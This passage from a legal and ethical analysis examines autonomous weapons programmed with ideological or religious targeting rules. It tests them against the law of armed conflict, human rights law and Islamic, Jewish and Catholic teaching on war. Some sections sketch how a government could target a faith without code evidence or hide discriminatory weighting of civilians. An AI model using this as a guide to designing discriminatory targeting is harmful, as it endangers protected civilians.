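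Some suppliers would refuse the work. Anthropic lost its business with the Pentagon over much less than an ideological rule. Such refusals would slow down a government that depended on one company's model, but ChatBIT suggests that a determined government could get around them by using a downloadable model. Researchers built ChatBIT on a Meta model they had already downloaded, and Meta could not take it back. Engineers can refuse as well, so a government that wanted the weapon because soldiers might disobey might have the same problem with its programmers.

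Finally, written rules leave evidence. A specification for the allegiance rule would have authors, dates and test results, which prosecutors could use to show what officials intended, while a spoken order may leave only the memories of the people who heard it. Officials who wanted to commit such a crime would therefore have a selfish reason to keep the rule out of the code.

### The balance for each rule

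The motives and costs fall differently on the four sample rules.

| Rule | Strongest reason to encode it | Strongest reason against | Alternative without ideological code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance rule | Killing on a large scale with few willing people | Most of the people it marks are not fighters | Order troops to attack the group, or send weapons to where it lives |
| Weighting rule | More strikes pass while the official limit stays the same | An ally or a leaked formula could expose it | Raise the limit for everyone, or ignore it in some districts |
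| Restraint rule | Approval at home and less harm to worshippers | Enemies can shelter near places of worship | Put the buildings on a no-strike list with fixed times |
| Loyalty rule | Protection from the ruler's own officers | Commanders may lose the use of the weapon in an emergency | Select and watch officers more closely |

A government would gain little by making the restraint rule permanent in software, because armed forces already use no-strike lists. The rule's drawbacks are manageable, since planners could allow exceptions or keep the times secret. The weighting rule is harder to justify, even on cynical grounds. A government that does not mind killing more civilians can raise the general limit, as Israel reportedly did in October 2023, without sorting bystanders by religion. Building the weighting rule into software makes sense mainly for a government that wants to protect some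 civilians, discount others and hide the difference from its own staff.

The alternative in the last column works much less well for the loyalty rule. A commander can order obedient soldiers to attack a political party, spare a mosque or disregard a community's deaths, but an order to stay loyal will not stop an officer who is planning a coup. A ruler who cannot rely on orders needs some physical or technical barrier, which software can provide.

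The loyalty rule is also the easiest to build, because a weapon can check a credential without having to recognise anyone's beliefs from the air. The United States has fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons since the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. These locks are not ideological, because the authority to release the weapon comes with an office. The loyalty rule adds a political test for holding the credential. In China, even this difference is small, because the Party's own commission is also the high command. A weapon that accepted orders only from that commission would both follow the normal chain of command and protect the Party. A state could therefore have much of the loyalty rule in service without anyone outside noticing.

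The rule is still risky for the ruler. If the few people with valid credentials die or lose contact during an invasion, the weapons may not defend the country. The rule would also offer little protection against a coup from inside the party.

Armed groups can attack civilians for their creed without weapons that carry a doctrine. In August 2014, fighters of the Islamic State, a jihadist group, overran the Sinjar region of Iraq, home to the Yazidi religious minority. They separated the men from the women and shot men and older boys who would not convert to Islam. They used rifles, and they identified Yazidis by occupying Yazidi villages.

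A government could target a religious group with autonomous weapons that contain no ideological rule. For example, it could choose a weapon whose target profile matches any moving vehicle, set the search area to a district where nearly everyone belongs to one faith, and launch it on the morning of a religious festival. The ideological choice would be in the mission order, so inspecting the software alone would not reveal it.

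## What would international law allow and forbid?

The law of armed conflict forbids the allegiance rule and permits the restraint rule if it protects every faith alike. It forbids the weighting rule in most cases where that rule would change what a weapon does, though lawyers disagree about whether the law's ban on discrimination applies to attacks. The loyalty rule can be lawful if officers without the ruling party's approval can still stop an attack. No court is known to have judged such a rule in a weapon, so these answers apply general law to hypothetical cases.

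### The sources of the law

Most of the detailed duties come from the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I, which governs wars between states. It had 175 parties in June 2025, according to the reference article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye have not signed it.

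Those states still have to follow customary law, the rules that states observe because they accept them as binding. A 2005 ICRC study identified 161 such rules. Its *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* marks whether each rule applies in wars between states, in civil wars or in both. This distinction matters for the allegiance rule because a government that wanted to kill the members of a party would most likely be targeting its own citizens, in a conflict that Additional Protocol I does not cover. The main rules on attacks apply in both kinds of war.

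### Distinction and the allegiance rule

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the duty of distinction between civilians and combatants, and Article 51(2) adds that civilians must not be the object of attack. In a war between states, enemy soldiers are lawful targets whatever they believe, except for medical and religious personnel and those who have surrendered or can no longer fight. A civilian does not become a lawful target by voting for the enemy's ruling party or sharing its beliefs.

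A weapon that applied the allegiance rule with an accurate membership list would aim precisely, but at people whom Article 51(2) protects, so better sensors would not fix the problem. Such an attack would not be "indiscriminate" in the usual legal sense. Article 51(4) uses that word for attacks that are not, or cannot be, directed at a specific military objective.

For the same reason, a common defence of autonomous weapons does not support the allegiance rule. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that distinction restricts how commanders use these weapons but is not a reason to ban them altogether. An anti-tank weapon that might hit a bulldozer can be lawful where no bulldozers are working. The equivalent for the allegiance rule would be a place where every party member was also a fighter, but there the weapon could look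 for fighters instead.

### Direct participation in hostilities

Both 1977 protocols protect civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but neither defines taking a direct part (ICRC 2006). The ICRC published its interpretation in 2009, in guidance written by its legal adviser Nils Melzer, but did not claim to change the law.

Under the guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it meets three conditions. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains two of them in detail. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, in one step. It must also be designed to support one side against the other. Carrying ammunition to a gun crew in action meets all three conditions. Voting for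 a party, donating to it or writing its leaflets does not, because any military harm depends on what other people later decide.

Under the guidance, people with a continuous combat function in an armed group may be attacked even between operations. The group's recruiters, fundraisers and propagandists count as civilians unless they also take a direct part in the fighting. Critics object that this favours irregular forces, because an army's cook is a lawful target and an armed group's cook is not. The United States takes a broader view of who belongs to an armed group, but the attacker must still show that a person belongs to an armed organisation. Party membership is not enough to show this, even if the party has an armed wing.

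The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status.

### The bombing of Serbian state television

The best-known test of whether political support can make something a target is NATO's bombing of the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade on 23 April 1999, during its air campaign over Kosovo. The attack killed 16 people. A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and reported in June 2000.

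NATO had said it attacked the station because it formed part of the Yugoslav armed forces' communications network and because it broadcast propaganda. The committee accepted that disrupting the network was a lawful aim. It thought that propaganda in support of a war did not make a broadcaster a lawful target, although inciting crimes, as a radio station had done in Rwanda, could. The committee recommended no investigation, and the prosecutor opened none. Amnesty International called the attack a war crime.

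The committee's report is not a judgment, and it applied the Article 52 test for objects. Under that test, a target must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. But if broadcasting a government's message to millions of people is not enough to create a lawful target, privately agreeing with the message cannot be. The same test covers party offices. An attacker could lawfully strike an office that housed a military command post, subject to the other rules, but not one that only printed election posters.

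### Party membership as evidence of fighting

A government might reply that it targets party members only because so many of them are fighters. Suppose 1,000 men live in a district and 10 of them are fighters. A party has 200 members there, including 6 of the fighters.

| | Men | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party members | 200 | 6 | 194 | 3% |
| Other men | 800 | 4 | 796 | 0.5% |

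Party members are six times as likely as other men to be fighters, so an analyst could truthfully report a strong link between the party and the armed group. But if a weapon attacked every member, 97% of its targets would be civilians, and it would not target four of the ten fighters because they aren't members.

A more careful government might treat membership as one clue among several. Suppose surveillance can detect a pattern of night-time movement shown by 80% of fighters and 1% of civilians. Among party members, it would flag about five fighters and two civilians, so a flagged member would have roughly a 71% chance of being a fighter. Among the other men, it would flag about three fighters and eight civilians, so a flagged man would have about a 29% chance. Software set to attack above 70% would kill a flagged party member but spare a flagged man who isn't a member, even though both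 had behaved the same way.

Lawyers disagree about how far the law permits using such clues. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) interviewed specialists and held a workshop with 15 experts in February 2025. According to SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, some of them thought generalised profiles were hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each target individually, while others stressed that the law leaves armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI concludes that a criterion falls outside that discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors.

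The membership clue makes the software in the example more accurate. But its errors are foreseeable and systematic, because every civilian it killed by mistake would be a party member. The government would have a stronger legal case if it used membership only to decide whom to watch more closely, and then required evidence of fighting that would justify an attack on anyone, party member or not.

Removing the party list may not be enough if the weapon still relies on proxies. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them.

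### Proportionality, precautions and the weighting rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I and Rule 14 of the ICRC's study set out the proportionality test, in which only a "concrete and direct" military advantage counts. The treaty refers to "civilian life" without distinguishing among civilians, so nothing in it allows a commander to count one civilian's death as half of another's.

The law does not set a maximum number of deaths either. If the weighting rule turned 12 expected deaths into 6, the attack might still be lawful, because a commander who saw the true figure could reasonably have accepted it for an important target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes a disagreement that affects whether the false figure matters in such a case. Some states and experts think that IHL regulates only the expected or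 actual effects of an attack, while others think that it also requires people to make the evaluations themselves. On the second view, the commander has not complied with the law, because the software halved the estimate before anyone weighed it.

The duty to take precautions avoids much of that disagreement. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires those who plan an attack to choose means and methods with the aim of avoiding, or at least minimising, harm to civilians. Suppose releasing a bomb from the north would probably kill three members of the disfavoured community, and releasing it from the south would kill two other people. The weighting rule scores these options as 1.5 and 2, so the software releases the bomb from the north, and one more person dies for no military reason. This breaches the duty even if three deaths would not have been excessive.

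SIPRI would find fault even with an accidental version of this, such as an estimate based on phone activity that misses people without phones. It considers that leaving a group out of the data breaches the duty of constant care for civilians in Article 57(1), and that negligence may be enough. A government that deliberately chose a weight of one half would have a much weaker defence than one that overlooked people by mistake.

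### The dispute over adverse distinction

In some attacks the weighting rule would pass both tests. A cautious army might set its general limit so low that even twice that limit would not be excessive, and it might have only one practical way to hit the target. Each attack would be proportionate, but one community would bear a higher risk than everyone else. Forbidding that would require a rule against discrimination.

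IHL bans adverse distinction on grounds such as race, religion and political opinion. According to SIPRI, treatment is arbitrary, and so forbidden, if it is unfavourable, affects people in a relevantly similar situation to others, depends on a characteristic such as race, and lacks an objective and reasonable justification. The weighting rule meets all four conditions because the software gives one bystander less protection than another at the same distance from the same target, when the two differ only in religion.

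Lawyers agree that the ban covers people in a party's power, such as prisoners of war, but disagree about whether it also covers decisions to attack.

The narrow reading relies on where the ban appears in the texts. SIPRI points out that the part of Additional Protocol I on methods of warfare does not mention the ban, and Article 75, which does, protects people in a party's power. The ICRC's study covers non-discrimination in its chapter on *Fundamental Guarantees*. The chapter's introduction limits those guarantees to people who are out of the fight and to civilians in a party's power who take no direct part in hostilities.

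Supporters of the wide reading answer that Rule 88 of the same study forbids adverse distinction in the *application* of humanitarian law, which includes the law on attacks. SIPRI cites French and Canadian military manuals that recognise the rule. Dvaladze (2024) argues in *Equality and Non-Discrimination in Armed Conflict*, a discussion of his book with four other lawyers, that discrimination can never be militarily necessary and can occur in hostilities as well as in detention.

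Some treaty provisions also fit the wide reading better. Article 9 of Additional Protocol I extends the ban to its entire part on the wounded and sick, including the prohibition on attacking medical units. A weapon that spared one faith's hospitals but not another's would therefore violate the ban during an attack. Additional Protocol II, a shorter treaty for some civil wars, requires all its provisions, including the prohibition on attacking civilians, to be applied without adverse distinction. But it has no express rule on proportionality, so even this text does not settle the case of the weighting rule.

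The narrow reading is a defensible interpretation of the wording. Oddly, though, it would forbid an army to give a prisoner less food because of his religion but allow it to accept a greater risk of killing his family for the same reason. SIPRI considers the question open and wants states to give their views. It adds that, whatever the answer, the duty of constant care arguably requires states to prevent discriminatory effects.

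Even lawyers who accept the wide reading expect violations to be hard to prove. Alexander Breitegger, a legal adviser at the ICRC who took part in the discussion with Dvaladze, notes that investigators would have to compare similar attacks in similar situations, and would rarely know enough about the military advantage of each. Encoding the rule in software would remove much of this difficulty, because an investigator with access to the software could enter the same strike twice, changing only the bystanders' religion, and compare the results.

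A separate finding of discrimination would matter even if an attack was already illegal. Another participant, the Kenyan lawyer Nelly Kamunde, calls the discrimination a "second-layer" violation. She gives the example of Soviet aircraft bombing farmland in 1984 in areas of Afghanistan where resistance was strong, and suggests one charge for attacking civilian property and another for singling out part of the population.

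The ban would probably not forbid a weapon that attacked only enemy soldiers of one sect. The law does not protect able-bodied soldiers from attack, so these attacks would not deny them any protection. The attacks could still be criminal if the aim was to destroy the group. The weapon would also have to spare any soldier who surrendered, whatever their sect.

### The restraint rule

IHL sets a minimum standard and does not require a state to attack every lawful target. The restraint rule overlaps with existing protections. A place of worship is normally a civilian object, and Article 52(3) requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that it is not being used for military purposes. Article 53 further protects places of worship that belong to the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples. If the enemy fires rockets from a church, the church can become a lawful target. The restraint rule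 would still protect the church during prayers, which is more than the law requires.

A rule that only restrains a weapon can still cause harm if engineers write it carelessly. Suppose a weapon waits for prayers to end, then strikes while hundreds of worshippers are walking home past the target. The delay was meant to protect them, but it would have increased the danger, and those who planned the attack could have breached their duty to minimise civilian harm. The software would need to estimate again who was nearby before it fired.

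The legal position changes if the rule protects only one faith. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the law allows "favourable distinctions", such as treating the most severely wounded first. Triage responds to a medical need, whereas protecting only churches or only mosques depends on which religion people follow. A government would have a weak defence if it said that other believers lose nothing because they keep the protection the law already gives them. It could make the same claim about the weighting rule by presenting half weight for one community as double weight for everyone else, with a limit twice as high, and the software would approve exactly the same strikes.

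On the wide reading of adverse distinction, protecting only one faith would therefore be discrimination unless the state had an objective reason for it. For example, if only one faith was holding a large outdoor festival that week, planners could suspend strikes near it because of the crowds. They could show that this was their real reason by doing the same for any other gathering of that size. On the narrow reading, the preference would probably not violate IHL, as long as every attack near the other faiths' buildings met the ordinary tests.

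A rule that names every faith can also favour some of them in practice. SIPRI's example of this kind of indirect discrimination is an army that serves all its prisoners the same meals, including those whose religion forbids the food. A timetable that covered Friday noon and Sunday morning would leave out Saturday synagogue services and faiths without fixed hours of worship. Using sensors instead might not solve the problem. SIPRI warns that a system trained on unrepresentative data could mistake local religious practices around a building for enemy activity, so worshippers from a small sect might be in more danger during their ceremonies than at other times.

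### The loyalty rule

A state may decide which of its officers can order an attack, and IHL does not forbid choosing them by political party. The difficulty arises after launch, because Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Rule 19 of the ICRC's study requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

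Suppose a party-approved colonel launches a weapon at a barracks and then loses contact with it. A captain nearby sees a school bus stop at the gate and orders the weapon to abort, but it rejects the order because she lacks the party's credential. The state might argue that stopping the attack was not feasible, but that argument would be weak because the state, for a political reason, designed the weapon so that she could not stop it. Boulanin and colleagues conclude more generally that using an autonomous weapon would be unlawful if its users could not limit its operation and effects as the law requires.

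Engineers could fix most of this by making the weapon accept orders to attack only from approved officers, but orders to stop from any officer in the chain of command. A ruler who feared a coup might object, since disloyal officers could then switch off his defences. The duty to stop unlawful attacks therefore conflicts with the main purpose of the loyalty rule.

Surrender raises the same problem. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. If an enemy platoon surrendered to the captain and the weapon refused her order to cease fire, it could kill people who had become her prisoners.

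The weapon might instead recognise the surrender itself, though experts disagree about how well it could. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that soldiers must surrender clearly, for example by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, and that machines can reliably recognise such signals. It adds that attackers are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them, so less is expected of a pilot than of an infantryman standing over a wounded enemy. Participants at SIPRI's workshop considered a hypothetical munition that held fire when it detected arms raised above a head. Several objected that people in different cultures surrender in different ways, and that training data contains few real examples. Most agreed that a weapon unable to recognise local forms of surrender could not lawfully attack people.

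A weapon that rejects a human order to stop is harder to justify than one that obeys it, whether or not machines can reliably recognise surrender. If they may miss a surrender, the weapon needs the order as a safeguard. If they recognise surrender reliably, the order will usually confirm what the weapon has already detected, so obeying it will rarely change what the weapon does.

The second half of the loyalty rule, never acting against the party, raises few objections as long as it only rules out targets. It becomes unlawful if the software protects party members by putting other civilians at greater risk. If the software selected a release point likely to kill five bystanders because the alternative might kill one party official, the attack would breach the duty to minimise harm in the same way as the weighting rule.

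### Human rights law

IHL applies only in armed conflict, and Additional Protocol II excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A government that used armed drones against protesters, or to resist a coup in its first hours, would often have to meet the stricter standards of human rights law.

The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily (Article 6), and they cannot suspend that right in an emergency. During armed conflict, IHL helps determine which killings are arbitrary. Police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life or prevent serious injury (Human Rights Watch, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, 2025).

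Police therefore may not kill people for belonging to a group, as an army may kill enemy soldiers. They may shoot a gunman who is about to fire, but not the same man asleep at home. The allegiance rule fails this test because it identifies people by membership, whether or not they pose a threat. A weapon with the loyalty rule would have to meet the test every time it fired, whoever had authorised it.

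Human Rights Watch, which helped found a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, goes further and argues that autonomous weapons could hardly ever meet the policing standard, because they cannot read a person's intentions or talk someone down. Better systems could weaken this argument, since it is partly a prediction about technology, but the objection to the allegiance rule does not depend on any such prediction.

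Article 18 of the Covenant also protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people practise a religion on grounds such as public safety, but they may not restrict the freedom to hold one, even in an emergency. Killing someone for a belief clearly violates this freedom. The weighting rule violates it less obviously, because people who knew that the army gave their deaths half the weight of others' would have a reason to hide or leave their faith, and Article 18 forbids coercion that impairs the freedom to have a religion. A secret rule would not create that pressure, but it would still violate Articles 2 and 26, which forbid discrimination on grounds including religion and political opinion.

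Governments could also violate the right to privacy before a weapon fires, because the allegiance and weighting rules need data on people's politics or religion. Human Rights Watch argues that the mass surveillance needed to gather data for such systems is neither necessary nor proportionate. SIPRI notes that the usual remedy for biased software is more detailed data about local people, which can also require more surveillance. The restraint rule would need far less personal information if it used a timetable of prayers.

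These rights do not bind every government equally. China has signed the Covenant but has not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but maintains that it does not apply outside American territory. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, thinks a state's duties can extend to people abroad affected by its military activities. Human rights law is therefore most useful when a government that has accepted the treaty uses a weapon against its own population.

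### The Martens clause

Treaty drafters cannot anticipate every weapon. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed a clause for cases that no treaty covers, and Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I contains a modern version. In such cases, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

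Lawyers read the Martens Clause in three ways. The most cautious think it only reminds states that customary law continues to apply. Others use it to interpret unclear rules. The most ambitious treat humanity and public conscience as sources of law in themselves, which could make a weapon illegal without a specific ban. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but it did not find nuclear weapons illegal in all circumstances. This suggests that the clause is unlikely to prohibit a weapon when powerful states disagree.

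The clause adds little to the case against the allegiance rule, because distinction already forbids attacks on civilians. It could matter more in the dispute over adverse distinction, where a lawyer could cite the principles of humanity as a reason to prefer the wide reading, under which an army may not discount civilians' lives because of their faith. The clause is also an answer to a government that claims to be free to encode any rule that no treaty mentions.

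Public conscience is harder to use because there is no agreed way to measure it. Campaigners cite opinion polls and statements by religious leaders, and a government with an official doctrine could cite its own clergy or party congress in reply. The clause refers to a single public conscience, not one for each country, so a doctrine's popularity at home would not be enough. But the clause does not settle questions that divide people around the world, as special protection for a holy site might.

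## Could a weapon be made to follow religious law?

A weapon could follow some religious rules of war, mainly those that depend on a place, a date or a kind of person that sensors can recognise. It could not work out whether a war is a last resort or whether a ruler has the right intention, so someone would have to give it the answer. No weapon is publicly known to apply religious law.

### The instructions attributed to Abu Bakr

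Abu Bakr, the first caliph, led the Muslim community from 632 to 634 and sent armies into Syria. The *Muwatta*, a legal collection by the eighth-century jurist Malik ibn Anas, attributes ten instructions to him. They forbid an army commander to kill women, children or the old and infirm, to cut down fruit trees, or to slaughter sheep and camels except for food. Malik's informant was born long after Abu Bakr died, so the exact wording is uncertain. Just before the list, Abu Bakr tells the commander to leave alone people who claim to have devoted themselves to God. Jurists took these people to be monks and hermits.

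The rule on fruit trees would be the easiest to encode, because engineers could load a map of orchards. Recognising women and children is harder. Azeem and colleagues cite audits which found that person-detection software was more likely to miss them. Jurists generally agreed that a woman who fights loses her protection, so the weapon would have to judge conduct as well as age and sex.

A no-strike list that included a monastery could protect the monks inside it. To recognize monks traveling on the road, a weapon would have to rely on a sign such as their robes, which an enemy soldier could also wear.

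The same passage orders the commander to strike people who have shaved the middle of their heads. Some later commentators thought this meant clergy who joined the war or urged others to fight, which would make their conduct the reason for attacking them. But a programmer who took the sentence literally would create a target profile based on a religious haircut, which a camera could detect more easily than devotion to God.

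### Maimonides and the open side of a city

Maimonides, a twelfth-century rabbi and philosopher, wrote the *Mishneh Torah*, a code of Jewish law. In its *Laws of Kings and Their Wars* (6:7), he says that an army besieging a city to capture it must surround it on only three sides, so that anyone who wants to can escape alive.

Engineers could turn the rule that besiegers must leave one side of a city open into a zone where weapons hold fire, but the rule applies to the siege as a whole. Suppose four drones each guard three sides of a city, and each leaves a different side open. Every drone follows the rule, yet three drones cover each side and nobody can leave. All four drones would have to leave the same side open, and someone would have to check that the exit did not lead into a minefield.

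The rule also requires more restraint than the law of armed conflict. An army may normally attack retreating enemy soldiers, but Maimonides lets anyone flee, so the weapon would have to spare armed men who used the exit.

Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi, gave two reasons for the rule. It teaches compassion towards enemies, and people who can escape fight less desperately. He applied it only to discretionary wars, which a king chooses to fight, and not to wars that religious law commands. The software would therefore need information about which kind of war it was being used in. According to Maimonides (5:2), a king needs the approval of a court of 71 judges to start a discretionary war, and no such court has sat since antiquity.

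### Last resort and right intention

The Catholic just-war tradition is mostly about whether a government may fight at all. In the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 40), the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas requires a proper authority, a just cause and a right intention. The modern *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (paragraph 2309) adds the condition of last resort, which is that other ways of stopping the aggressor must have proved impractical or ineffective.

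A weapon's sensors cannot detect whether another month of negotiations would have worked. Planning software could summarise the failed talks, but the *Catechism* leaves the final prudential judgement to those responsible for the common good. On that view, a machine's assessment would not meet the condition even if correct.

Intention would be even harder for a weapon to check. Suppose two governments destroy identical bridges with identical weapons, one to stop an invasion and the other for revenge. The weapons' sensor readings would be the same, but Aquinas would condemn the second attack. Following Augustine, he counts the desire for revenge among the evils of war. His condition applies to the people waging the war, so a government seeking revenge would violate it even though its weapon feels no such desire.

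| Rule | What software could check | What people would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Leave monks alone | Whether a target is inside a listed monastery | Whether someone elsewhere is a monk and is staying out of the fighting |
| Spare fruit trees | Maps and images of orchards | Whether military need allows an exception |
| Leave one side of a city open | The positions of all the besieging weapons | Whether the rule covers this war and the exit is safe |
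| Fight only as a last resort | Whether an official has certified it | Whether the official is right |
| Fight with a right intention | Whether an official has certified it | Why the government is really fighting |

### Choosing an authority

Even a rule about visible facts needs an interpreter. The twelfth-century judge and philosopher Ibn Rushd (Averroes) recorded in his legal handbook *Bidayat al-Mujtahid* that Muslim jurists disagreed about whether hermits, the blind, the old and peasants could be killed in war. He traced the dispute to a disagreement over why enemies may be killed. Jurists who thought the reason was unbelief exempted few men, while those who thought it was the ability to fight exempted men who could not or did not fight.

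Software based on the first view would apply an ideological rule, because it would select people by their faith. Software based on the second would come closer to the modern duty of distinction. Either could be described as applying Islamic law, so an official who approved a weapon "programmed with Islamic law" would not know whom it would spare.

Two rabbis had a similar disagreement in 1982, when Israeli forces besieged Palestinian fighters in Beirut. Shlomo Goren, then Israel's Ashkenazi chief rabbi, argued that the army had to leave the fighters a way out. Shaul Yisraeli, another leading rabbi, replied that Maimonides' rule covers a siege meant to capture a city, not one meant to destroy the enemy force inside it. An autonomous weapon used in that siege would have needed opposite settings depending on which rabbi's reading it was built to follow.

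Rules tied to dates can be disputed too. The Quran (2:217) treats fighting in the sacred months as a grave matter. Most classical jurists thought later verses had lifted the restriction, but the early Meccan scholar Ata ibn Abi Rabah thought it still applied. Muslim authorities may also start a month on different days, depending on how they establish the new moon, so a weapon would have to follow one authority's calendar.

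### Freezing a ruling

Encoding a ruling also fixes it at one moment, but the religious authority who issued it may later revise it or die. In Twelver Shia Islam, the main religion of Iran, most jurists hold that a believer may not begin to follow a jurist who has already died. A munition could spend ten years in storage with a dead jurist's rulings in its software, and a living jurist would have to decide whether those rulings were still valid.

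Catholic teaching on war was in dispute in 2026. Pope Leo XIV questioned in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, whether just-war theory remains valid in modern warfare, according to *Encyclical*, a news report carried by the American bishops' conference (USCCB). InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny said in November that the Pope considers the theory superseded.

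Czerny's remark may go further than the encyclical. The text reproduced by CCJR (2026) still refers to the principle that armed force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence. Programmers who had encoded the *Catechism*'s conditions in 2025 would not know whether to delete them all, keep them all or keep only the last-resort condition.

### The Vatican's objection

The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, said through its Geneva ambassador in 2021 that the human capacity for moral judgement cannot be "replaced by, or programmed into, a machine" (quoted in National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*). That would rule out even a machine with Catholic moral judgement.

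*Antiqua et nova*, a document on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, calls lethal autonomous weapons a cause for "grave ethical concern" because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment. It repeats Pope Francis's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. At the G7 summit in June 2024, Francis distinguished a machine's "choice" from a human "decision". He said a machine picks among options using set criteria or statistics, while a person can also decide in the heart. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero told a United Nations meeting that the two differ ethically, according to Vatican News (2024).

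The Holy See restated the argument in a position paper for the CCW review conference in Geneva. Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, dates the paper to 19 November 2026 and quotes its claim that machines "can make only calculations". The Holy See argues that a person making a moral judgement also uses conscience, takes personal responsibility and recognises others as people.

According to the summary in *Santa Sede*, from the Latin American church network RIIAL, a weapon must obey the law of armed conflict, but that is not enough. Even if it complied, the question would remain whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. The paper also argues that proportionality requires interpretation, good faith and prudent judgement, which it calls uniquely human virtues.

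In its paper, the Holy See calls for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, and a ban on any that target people or would foreseeably kill or injure people by accident, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A weapon that attacked soldiers would fall under this ban even if it never fired near a mosque or church during prayers. The Geneva conference agreed only to work on an instrument over the next two years, according to Avvenire's *A Ginevra un'Intesa di facciata sui killer robot* (2026).

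The Holy See's main objection concerns what moral judgement is, so technology that makes fewer mistakes would not answer it. Ecumenical News' *Vatican speaks out in 'killer robots' debate at UN* reports that in 2021 the Holy See also warned the Geneva experts that self-learning weapons without direct human supervision could misidentify targets because of bias from limited data. Better data and testing could reduce that risk.

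The main objection is much stronger against software that starts an attack than against software that only stops one. A bishop can decide in advance that nobody should bomb a particular monastery. The software then only has to compare coordinates, and letting it block a strike there does not delegate a decision to kill.

Some Catholic writers are less opposed to military AI. Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, describes his faith and profession as on opposite sides of a moral battlefield, and he favours responsible use. Word on Fire's *Autonomous weapon*, a commentary from a Catholic media organisation, agrees that machines should not make life-and-death decisions but considers a partial ban that depends on context. This partly overlaps with the Vatican's position. According to InfoVaticana, the November paper proposes regulating the weapons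 it does not ask states to prohibit.

### Muslim and Jewish arguments

Muslim and Jewish authorities have published much less on these weapons. Muslim, Christian and Buddhist groups joined a 2023 interfaith statement calling for united action, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). The Israeli scholar Nadav Berman found in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that Jewish legal scholars had hardly discussed offensive autonomous weapons.

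Muslim jurists could look for guidance in older rulings on catapults, which, like autonomous weapons, hit people nobody had chosen as targets. The eighth-century jurist al-Shaybani allowed attackers to keep using arrows and catapults against a besieged enemy who sheltered behind Muslim children, provided they aimed at the enemy and not the children. His older contemporary al-Awzai forbade such attacks.

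A supporter of autonomous weapons could cite al-Shaybani to argue that a weapon can be lawful even if its user does not control exactly whom it hits. An opponent could reply that al-Shaybani still required a person to aim, and that a soldier who launches a weapon to search a district does not aim at anyone in particular. Al-Shaybani did not consider weapons that find their own targets, so both arguments rely on analogy.

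### Restraint and permission

One argument for weapons that follow religious law is that it has many rules of mercy. For example, Maimonides would let armed enemies escape, and the instructions attributed to Abu Bakr protect even trees. A government that added such rules to a weapon that already complied with the law of armed conflict could make it less deadly.

But the same texts permit or command killing that modern law forbids. In the chapter with the siege rule, Maimonides says that if a city refuses terms of peace in a discretionary war, the army kills its adult men (6:4). He also codifies the biblical commands to leave nobody alive among the seven Canaanite nations and Amalek, an ancient enemy of Israel. He adds that the memory of the seven nations has perished (5:4), and many rabbis hold that nobody can identify Amalek's descendants today. The commands therefore have no targets today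 unless an official enters a living people in the weapon's software as "Amalek".

The Islamic State's treatment of the Yazidis shows how much can depend on such a label. In October 2014 the group's magazine *Dabiq* defended enslaving Yazidi women on the grounds that Yazidis were polytheists, not "People of the Book" with a right to protection. More than 120 Muslim scholars had already condemned the group's crimes in an open letter to its leader. They argued that Islamic law treats Yazidis like the Magians, or Zoroastrians, whom early Muslims had protected. A weapon's designers could encode either position by changing one entry in a table of religions.

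A religious restraint may also protect only believers. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, banned the use of crossbowmen and archers against Christians but did not mention anyone else (canon 29). A similar rule in a drone could stop it from firing in a Christian village but not in a Muslim one, which would be discrimination on the wide reading of adverse distinction.

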